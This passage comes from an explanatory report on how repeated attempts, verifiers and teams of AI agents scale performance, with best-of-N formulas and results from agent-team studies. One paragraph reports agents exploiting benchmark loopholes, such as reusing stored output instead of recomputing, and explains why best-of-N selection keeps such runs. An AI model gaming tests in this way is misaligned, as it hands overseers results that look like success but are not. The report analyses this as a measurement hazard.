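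The benefit of repeated attempts on a set of competitive programming problems depended on the model. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 percent of the problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Coverage of a whole benchmark grows more slowly than the formula might suggest because the issues differ in difficulty. DeepSeek solves some of them nearly every time and others rarely or never, so after a few attempts mostly hard ones remain. If it had had a 15.9 percent chance on every issue, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of them and 250 attempts practically all.

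Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this slowdown mathematically in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k, which they confirmed on 128 maths problems. Across a benchmark, however, the unsolved share often shrinks only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some positive constant b, because a few problems with tiny success chances come to dominate the average. For example, if the success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. If every problem instead had a 50 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, nine attempts would leave an average of only 0.2 percent unsolved.

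The exponent b depends on how many problems have success chances close to zero. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

### Starting again or carrying on

One agent that makes 100 attempts in a row, starting afresh each time, has the same coverage as 100 agents working at once. By the strict standard, independent agents close no capability gap, because one agent that kept restarting would eventually get the same result. But the wait could be very long. At 12 hours per attempt, 10,000 attempts in a row would take almost 14 years.

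Restarting is not the same as letting one agent carry on, and it can work much better. On the machine-learning task where Wang and colleagues found that two cooperating agents beat one agent given twice as long, the pair's lead came mainly from having a second attempt. The better of two independent agents scored 57.6 on average after 6 hours each, against 57.4 for the cooperating pair and 52.7 for the single agent. (The 6-hour scores come from the midpoint of 12-hour runs, and agents with a 6-hour deadline might have paced themselves differently.)

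*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer sessions soon stopped helping. Its General AgentBench combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for web search, programming, reasoning and the use of online services. An agent sees all 301 of the benchmarks' tools at once and must work out which ones it needs. The researchers made five models keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy often rose at first and then levelled off or fell, partly because agents abandoned correct answers as their context grew. On search tasks, for instance, Qwen3-235B scored 5 percent with 64,000 tokens of context, 20 percent with 112,000 and 18 percent with 128,000.

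### The best score among many attempts

Many tasks give each attempt a graded score, and the best score is what matters. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of N scores has the highest Z, so the expected best score is μ + σ·a_N, where a_N is the average value of the largest of N such draws.

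This number grows very slowly. The chance that a draw exceeds a level z shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), and the largest of N draws tends to be near the level that only one draw in N exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). This approximation is too high for realistic numbers of agents (3.03 instead of the exact 2.51 for N = 100), so the predictions below use exact values. They are for the same machine-learning task, Graph Node Classification, on which single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8.

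| Independent agents | a_N | Predicted best score | Measured best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 90.3 | not measured |

The first tenfold increase in agents adds about 18 points, the second 11 and the third 9. On Naam's ladder, these returns are weaker than logarithmic. The close match at 100 agents is partly luck. The researchers had only 101 runs, so the measured figure is almost entirely the score of the single best run.

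Wang and colleagues found the same flattening on all 12 of their tasks, which ranged from geophysics to formal proofs. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100 agents, and 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent.

The normal model fails when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Best-of-N depends only on the upper end of the distribution, which a mean and standard deviation can describe poorly. In a task about placing advertisements on a grid, several runs failed badly, which lowered the average and inflated the standard deviation. Under the model, a larger standard deviation also implies higher top scores, so it predicted a best score of 107 for 100 agents, although the maximum was 100 and the measured best was 77.3. In a task about writing fast code for graphics processors, scores clustered just below a ceiling of about 12, but the model predicted 15.5. On 9 of the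 12 tasks, its prediction for 100 agents was higher than any agent's score.

The formula also explains why repetition does little for some strong models. These experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model whose runs vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored high but varied little between runs, so its σ is small and extra attempts add little to its best score. On a task that involved filling in missing proofs in Lean, using the better model helped far more than running 95 more attempts. The best of five GPT-5.6-sol agents averaged 47.9 out of 100, while the best of 100 Qwen agents scored 19.0.

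### Why a faulty test sets a ceiling

Coverage assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. A wrong program, for example, can pass if the tests miss its mistake.

Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right and always pass the tests, and 5 percent of wrong attempts pass too. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises coverage from 63 percent to almost 100 percent, but the answer that the harness returns still has only a 17 percent chance of being right, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

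If attempts succeed at rate p and a fraction f of wrong attempts pass the tests, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)f). This ceiling is lowest on the hardest tasks, where repetition would otherwise help most. With the same tests and a success rate of 0.01 percent, only 0.2 percent of accepted answers would be right.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of short Python exercises. They let models try until a program passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off the decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false passes more often, and many of them could not have matched a single attempt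 by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Extra attempts can make the result worse, because exercises differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On each attempt, it has an 87 percent chance of writing a correct program for the easier 58 percent of exercises and a 13 percent chance for the rest. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. The first attempt therefore has a 56 percent chance of producing a correct program that passes and an 11 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the tests reject the first two attempts, the exercise is almost certainly hard, and the chances on the third are 15 percent for a correct program and 21 percent for a wrong one that passes. If shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even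 if computing is free.

When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

These models are old and the exercises are easy, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Its height depends on the tests, and even widely used tests miss many wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the stronger tests rejected 19.8 percent of them.

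A patch can also pass the tests without being fit to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Independent repetition is poorly suited to closing this gap because it produces more first drafts and no revisions.

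### When agents choose among their own answers

Outside benchmarks there is often no test at all, and a model has to judge the attempts. Li and colleagues studied this by running each task up to four times. In one of their methods, the model that had produced the attempts compared them two at a time and kept the better one until a single answer remained. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 were:

| Type of task | One attempt right | At least one of four right | Answer the model chose from four right |
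|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 26.6% | 38.2% | 32.7% |
| Programming | 23.8% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Reasoning | 33.3% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Tool use | 60.1% | 80.9% | 56.0% |

The model captured about 70 percent of the possible gain in programming but less than 20 percent in reasoning, and in tool use its choice was worse than taking the first attempt. Across the five models, coverage rose by roughly half between one attempt and four, but selection consistently captured only part of the increase.

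Although GPT-5 is a stronger model, it generally did worse at judging the models' attempts than the models themselves did, and it sometimes rejected a correct answer even when that was the only one to consider. Li and colleagues suspect that a model's own way of working is easier for it to assess. When they gave two of the models 8 and 16 attempts, the gap between coverage and selection remained, although pairwise comparison began to improve faster.

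Brown and colleagues had found a much larger gap on maths problems. When they increased the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They also tested ways of selecting an answer, including majority voting and a separate model trained to score answers. The best method's success rate rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, because neither voting nor scoring could reliably identify the correct answers.

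Selection has improved since, mostly in modest steps. The method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a model compare attempts in pairs and give a probability for each possible grade. Averaging over these probabilities separates attempts more finely than a single grade would. Nvidia used the method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where independent agents attempted each task and the same model then chose among the attempts. This raised scores on three software benchmarks by 1.1, 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points. On part of BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web searches, it closed about 70 percent of the gap between the score from one attempt and the score from a perfect choice among three.

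*SWE-Master* (2026) reports a closer match between selection and coverage in programming. Its selector is a model trained to predict the results of a project's tests without running them. Such a selector can't be expected to catch mistakes that the tests themselves miss.

Some of the agents can check attempts instead of making them. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), agents with separate roles examine each attempt. They were better at choosing among attempts than the previous leading method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and also caught solutions that the benchmark's own checker had wrongly accepted.

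### Raising the ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues agree that the ceiling comes from the verifier and can be raised, and they recommend treating verification as a field of research in its own right. The ceiling disappears when a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker such as Lean. Every gain in coverage is then a gain in problems solved. A proof checker may fail to confirm some correct proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, but further attempts can usually make up for that. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

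Better tests have a similar but weaker effect in programming. In the example above, if 0.1 percent of wrong attempts passed the tests instead of 5 percent, 91 percent of accepted answers would be right instead of 17 percent. The missing test is often simple. In one case from *SWE-ABS*, 25 faulty patches passed because the original test tried only passwords made of text.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two models to look for tests that check for details the task description does not require. Both models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in the harder SWE-bench Pro. Another model then relaxed the flagged tests, which allowed 61 percent of the patches that had failed only because of the evaluation tests to pass. Relaxing a test may also let wrong patches through, so each repaired test needs to be checked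 to confirm that it accepts correct patches and still rejects wrong ones. With many attempts, an overly strict test may do little damage if some correct attempt happens to satisfy it, but the harness then picks that attempt for a reason unrelated to its quality.

In everyday work, agents usually have to write their own tests. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and warned that tests written by models could make the problem worse. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well model-written tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones on 619 software tasks. Rejecting wrong patches well was not enough to make a test reliable.

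Selection also makes cheating more likely to affect the result. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that exploited known loopholes in two of their graphics-processor tasks. In an earlier version of one task, a program could score well by reusing its stored output instead of repeating the calculation. The coverage formula applies to loopholes as well as solutions. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a trick that earns the top score, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred agents finds it, and best-of-N will then keep that agent's work and discard the honest attempts.

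## Agents that share findings: can a team do what no single agent can?

Agents in a flat team share findings that best-of-N discards. Researchers can tell whether sharing helps only by comparing a team with the same number of independent agents. Two groups published large comparisons of this kind in autumn 2026.

### Five agents in an unfamiliar game

Park and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, put the agents in each flat team in one computing environment with a shared log, a list of scores and a list of failed ideas. The researchers told the agents to post findings with enough evidence for others to repeat them, to spend some effort trying to disprove the leading idea, and to switch to a quite different approach after three attempts without progress.

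The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. On each level, an agent could make up to five times as many moves as the benchmark's human baseline. Each agent played its own copy of the game, so a teammate's success did not clear the level for it, but it could learn the rules from a teammate's moves without using any of its own. Agents on a team had to pause when they got ahead until their teammates caught up, but independent agents did not. A game counted as solved if any member of the group cleared every level.

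Averaged over the 25 games, teams of five solved a game in 8.0 percent of trials, compared with 2.2 percent for five independent agents. Teams of three did so in 4.6 percent of trials, compared with 1.4 percent for three independent agents. Park and colleagues calculate that 33 independent agents would be needed to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three. A team of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five independent agents, but 33 independent agents would use 4.9 times as many as the team.

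All the successes came from four games:

| Game | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |

FT09 and LP85 alone account for about 87 percent of the difference. The figure of 33 agents depends heavily on chance, because AR25 and SB26 were each solved only once in 64 single-agent trials, which gives a best-of-five rate of 7.8 percent. A group of 33 drawn from those 64 trials would include the successful one about half the time. The group therefore matches the team's average by solving AR25 and SB26 more often than the team did, while never solving LP85. If single agents had solved each of those two games twice, about 21 independent agents would have been enough, and if they had never solved either, no number of agents would have matched the team. The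 result on LP85 does not depend on this kind of luck.

The teams made some progress on games they never finished. On average, they got further than the best of five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games. They got less far on the other 7, by at most 0.85 of a level.

Individual team members played better too. The official ARC-AGI-3 score rewards agents for clearing levels in few moves. An agent working alone averaged 3.8 percent, while the average member of a team of five scored 8.9 percent, about the same as the best of five independent agents. The team's advantage therefore came from more than having five chances to produce one good player.

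A single agent did not match the team even with extra moves. On SB26, as on LP85, Park and colleagues gave it as many moves as a whole team, and it never finished the game.

### Building on partial results

A packing task shows in more detail how agents use each other's work. The agents write a program that packs 100 to 10,000 polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares, like Tetris pieces) into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases.

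Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents for three hours each, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent scored 0.883. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had set the previous record of 0.894 in *CORAL*, using four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that could search the web.

In the winning team, one agent noticed that the methods in use left enclosed gaps, and proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many filled squares as possible. Its program was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A teammate wrote a faster version from the description in the log, without looking at the code, and then made it try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best single agent tried to maximise contact too, but in three hours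 it did not get results as good from the idea.

Single agents did not catch up with teams when given more time. In runs of up to 72 hours with Opus 4.6, the better of two teams of four scored 0.922, and the best of 12 single agents scored 0.893. With Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.910 and 0.891. These are scores from the best runs, not averages, and results varied a lot between runs. For example, the Sonnet teams in the long runs did worse than the best three-hour team.

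The third task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working as a team for 96 hours wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes. The best human design took 2,461 bytes, but Park and colleagues did the final compression of that design themselves, so the independent agents are the better comparison for the team.

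According to the team's log, one agent found a design that reuses the same image filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Much later, the same agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team already had one of 1,970. Best-of-N would have discarded the larger version because it keeps only the best attempt. Instead, the agent combined its own way of saving space with a teammate's smaller scoring layer and got 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the values. However, Park and colleagues ran only one team on this task.

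Working together slowed the agents at first. The MNIST team trailed the independent agents for about an hour, and on ARC-AGI-3 the independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens.

Qu and colleagues also found that a team beat a single agent, but the comparison was less even. The task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor. Four Opus 4.6 agents with a shared memory cut the running time to 1,103 cycles, and one agent cut it to 1,350. But the team tested 596 versions of the program, while the single agent tested only 56.

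### Why it matters that agents can check progress

Park and colleagues attribute their results to what they call verified progress sharing. Once a score confirms that one agent has made an improvement, all the others can continue from there.

They illustrate it with a job that consists of m steps in a row. Let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for step j. Among k independent agents, one agent has to complete all the steps itself, so the group finishes when its fastest member does:

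T_independent = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

In a team, everyone moves on as soon as any member completes a step:

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + … + (min over i of X_im)

The team can never be slower, because it takes the fastest time on each step and no single agent has to be fast on all of them. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes an agent an hour on average, with times that vary randomly (an exponential distribution). The chances of finishing are then:

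| Arrangement | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One agent, 5 hours | 3% |
| Five independent agents, 5 hours each | 15% |
| Team of five, 5 hours each | over 99.9% |
| Team of five that follows only two distinct approaches, 5 hours each | 54% |
| One agent, 25 hours | over 99.9% |

The fourth row shows the effect of herding, where agents that copy one another too closely repeat the same search. The last row weakens the case for using this model as evidence of new ability, because a single agent that keeps making progress at a steady rate will finish everything the team finishes, but take five times as long. The model explains why a team beats independent agents, but by itself it supports the view that what teams add is speed.

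On LP85, however, a single agent allowed as many moves as the whole team usually got stuck early. A likely reason is that agents do not progress at a steady rate. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash slow down in long sessions. As their history grew, the agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. In teams of four working on a programming contest problem, the typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30.

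Tan and colleagues then continued runs that had stopped improving, either by having each agent make 30 more proposals in the same session or by deleting everything except the best program so far and having fresh agents start from it.

| Arrangement | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

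Restarting also cost only a little more than half as much, because the new sessions were short. Each figure is an average of just three runs, and the team's gains from restarting varied widely.

These results limit what sharing can explain. The teams also stopped improving, and before their first restart they were 13 percent ahead of independent agents on one task but slightly behind on another. If a single agent improves again after a restart, some of the failures of long single-agent runs come from a cluttered history rather than from working alone. Park and colleagues did not test a single agent that restarts from its own best result, which would show whether LP85 needs a team.

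Sharing should help less when agents cannot measure their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Agents can run some checks earlier, but these may be incomplete. In one task, the available check covers joining a mailing list but not receiving its announcements or leaving it. Without a reliable score along the way, the whole task is in effect one step, so the two formulas above give the same time.

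In that test, a single Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5 percent of the tasks, a team of two completed 60.7 percent, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4 percent. The team did not beat the independent agents, but the gap is only about one and a half tasks, and the comparison favours the independent agents because their figure is coverage, while the team submits a single result. A user with no way to test which of two attempts is right would probably do better with the team.

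A shared log also helps only if agents post useful findings in it. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, the paper by Park's group, reports several cases of agents learning from failures that others had posted. But *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents left to themselves often omitted negative results that would have let others rule out a wrong hypothesis. When agents reasoned more, they also concentrated on the most promising paths. In one task, the average number of different components they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, which reduced the benefit of communicating.

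### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues asked how best to arrange 100 agents. They compared 100 independent agents with ten separate flat teams of ten, and on four tasks also with one flat team of 100. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours on most tasks. Team members decided when to read the forum and post to it.

At a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Averaged over all 12, its score was 27 percent higher. A single team of ten also beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Some examples:

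| Task | Best of 10 independent agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 independent agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Carleson Formalization (proofs in Lean) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (graphics-processor code) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Borden Source Inversion (tracing groundwater pollution) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
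| Kimi-Linear Decode (graphics-processor code) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

KDA Chunk Forward is the best evidence here that teams can reach results that repeated independent runs do not. On that task, adding more independent agents stopped improving the best result, and eight of the ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents. On Kimi-Linear Decode, the teams did worse than independent agents, probably because almost every attempt fails and agents have little to share.

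Each side in these comparisons had equal agent-hours but not equal tokens. Depending on the task, a team member used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent. Wang and colleagues tested longer single-agent sessions on only one task, so a lone agent with several days might still do better on KDA Chunk Forward.

The best-of-N formula explains why ten teams can beat 100 agents even though they give the verifier only ten results to choose from. On Graph Node Classification, teams average 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, compared with 52.1 and 11.8 for single agents. The expected best scores are:

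- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92

Having ten results instead of 100 lowers the multiplier from 2.51 to 1.54. At the single agents' spread, that subtracts about 11 points, but cooperation raises the average by 27. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. The formula predicts the direction of the result on 9 of the 12 tasks but often gets the size wrong. On KDA Chunk Forward, it predicted a 0.8 percent gain for the teams, but the actual gain was 40 percent.

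### Why the large team and the managed team did worse

A team of 100 produces one result, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several. To beat ten teams of ten, its average score must exceed the best of their ten scores, which is about 92 on Graph Node Classification. The average fell on all four tasks when Wang and colleagues enlarged the team from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent, and on two tasks the large team scored below the best of 100 independent agents.

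Wang and colleagues blame copying, which spreads a good solution quickly in a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach. The forum may have contributed, because older findings were easy to miss. It held thousands of posts, and the large teams saw only the newest 100 titles and any they had not yet read. The researchers also ran a team of 100 only once or twice per task, because one such run on KDA Chunk Forward needs 140 high-end graphics processors at once for 12 hours. Ten is not always the best size, since two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100 on Graph Node Classification.

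Adding a manager made teams of ten agents perform worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. On the three tasks they report, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager, and a finding could reach another worker only if the manager passed it on.

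Something similar happened in a flat team of five in which one agent took charge. It divided up the search, settled a dispute with a single test and told its teammates what to submit next. They followed. One was told to hold back and spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting, while its submission rate fell by more than half. The team finished fourth out of ten. Such leaders appeared in only 5 of 707 runs.

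In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams with a manager did better than a single agent at rebuilding programs on ProgramBench, but cost three to seven times as much. They did not compare the teams with several independent agents, so their result is compatible with Wang's. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the workers' findings. Teams whose workers only explored the original program and helped to plan, while the manager wrote and tested the code, scored as well as teams whose workers helped at every stage, and cost half as much.

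### A search for software flaws

Anthropic tried a much larger flat team on a practical problem. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

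The team found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the team's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. So the team's advantage may have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, which independent agents could also have been given.

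The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so the team missed 9 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found. Anthropic reports that team members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It expects such coordination to beat independent search in future, though this experiment does not yet show that.

### A team or a better model?

Teams of agents running a smaller model can match a more expensive model on some tasks. A team of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents costs about $180 for 12 hours, as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. Wang and colleagues compared the two models on eight tasks, giving each side a budget equal to the cost of five GPT-5.6-sol agents. The Qwen teams won on four. On Carleson Formalization, for example, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6-sol agents reached 47.9. This comparison bases Qwen's cost on renting graphics processors. At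 typical prices per token, Qwen wins on six of the eight tasks.

GPT-5.6-sol kept its lead on the other tasks. On KDA Chunk Forward, the Qwen teams had done much better than independent Qwen agents by getting past a limit of their own model. GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, did not have that limit, and a single GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 20.2, compared with 16.5 for the best Qwen team.

When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, much of the teams' advantage disappeared. Teams and independent agents tied on three tasks. On a cybersecurity task where the best of ten Qwen teams had scored 7 out of 16 points, independent DeepSeek agents scored all 16, with fewer agents than the teams needed. Teams still helped on some tasks that remained hard for DeepSeek, including KDA Chunk Forward.

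Progress on ARC-AGI-3 makes the same point more dramatically. The best member of a Sonnet 4.6 team of five averaged 13.6 percent on the official score. By July a single Opus 5 agent had scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, as the benchmark's organisers report in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a single GPT-6 Astra agent scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9 percent. In that harness it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. (ARC Prize used a semi-private set of games and Park's group the public ones, so the scores are not exactly comparable.)

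A better harness can close much of the gap without a team or a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol on its own averaged 13.3 percent on the 25 public games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model scored 85.1 percent in a harness that let the agent write and run its own simulation of each game. A weakness that looks like a limit of a single agent may therefore come from the software around it.

On LP85, teams closed a real gap in what Sonnet 4.6 could do alone, but that gap disappeared when a better model arrived. Better models will probably also eliminate other gaps that teams close, since teams help most on tasks just beyond what their model can do alone.

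A team is more valuable when no better model is available. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model when Park's group ran it on the MNIST task, and four days of independent work did not get it below 3,160 bytes. People who already use the strongest model they can get can still let several copies share findings, provided the copies have a score to check those findings against.

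## Dividing the work: serial steps and the cost of coordination

In most of the flat teams described so far, every agent worked on the whole task. When a team divides the task instead, the time saved depends on how much of the work has to happen in order and how much effort goes into keeping the parts compatible.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent needs 10 hours to write the word-processor converter. It spends the first hour on the overall design, which must come before everything else, and the other nine hours on parts that different agents could write at the same time. With N agents, the job takes 1 + 9/N hours. Ten agents finish in 1.9 hours, 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and 100 agents finish in 1.09 hours, 9.2 times as fast. The design still takes an hour however many agents there are, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

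The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer processors in 1967. If one agent needs time T and a share s of the work is serial, meaning that it must happen in sequence, N agents need sT + (1 − s)T/N. Dividing T by this gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

| Serial share of the work | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
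|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | almost 2 | 2 |

The law assumes that one agent could finish the job alone, so it has no bearing on capability gaps.

It does suggest a more pessimistic reading of Anthropic's ProgramBench results, in which three agents worked 1.8 times as fast as one and five agents 2.2 times. Both figures fit a job that is about one-third serial. If so, even 100 agents would be only about three times as fast as one, whereas the earlier estimate of λ = 0.5 implies ten times. The two measurements used small teams and different models, so they can't show which forecast is right.

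### Why messages can grow with the square of team size

Amdahl's law also leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and about 50 million for 10,000.

Suppose each agent in the 10-hour job must spend 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, reading messages from each teammate. The job then takes 1 + 9/N + 0.01(N − 1) hours. Ten agents finish in 1.99 hours and 30 agents in 1.59, but 100 agents take 2.08 hours, longer than ten. The 100 agents together spend 99 hours reading messages, almost ten times the original job. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, a standard extension of Amdahl's, has this form and allows for teams that slow down as they grow.

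A manager reduces the number of communication channels because each worker talks only to the manager. But the manager can become a bottleneck, as in the managed teams that Wang and colleagues tested.

Agents can also talk to only a few of their teammates. The number of messages grows with the square of team size only if every agent has to keep up with every other agent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had 10,000 agents and 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one recipient, at least 94 percent of the pairs of agents never exchanged one.

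### Twenty small functions

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team consisted of copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each job was to write 20 small Python functions for a maths library, an analysis of sales data or a program that draws vector graphics.

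The researchers made three versions of each job. In the most divisible version, 18 of the functions were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each function needed the one before it, and in the most serial version the chain had 16. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could complete these versions at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one agent, respectively.

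When the researchers assigned the functions in advance, teams gained the most speed on the most divisible jobs and almost none on the most serial ones. Even on the most divisible jobs, the median speed-up of 2.19 was significantly below the law's limit, mainly because of the Gemini and GPT teams. The Claude teams did not fall significantly short of it.

Letting the agents choose which functions to write made the teams much slower. Across all the jobs, the median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 when agents chose for themselves, so a typical self-organising team took longer than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on. In one run, all three Gemini agents claimed the same function, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Self-organising teams had a median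 of 19 failed tests while working, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

Agents with nothing to do kept using tokens. In one Gemini run, 45 percent of the replies did not advance the job, and an idle agent repeatedly offered help and congratulated its teammate. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

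Self-organisation did have one advantage. When an agent was slow, the others could take over functions it had not yet started, so they spent less time waiting for it.

The comparison favours the self-organising teams in one way, because Mieczkowski and colleagues left out runs that did not finish after repeated tries, and only these teams had needed repeats. But it also puts them at a disadvantage, because a model can write one small function so quickly that even a short discussion takes a long time by comparison. On larger parts, the same discussion would take up a smaller share of the work.

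### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

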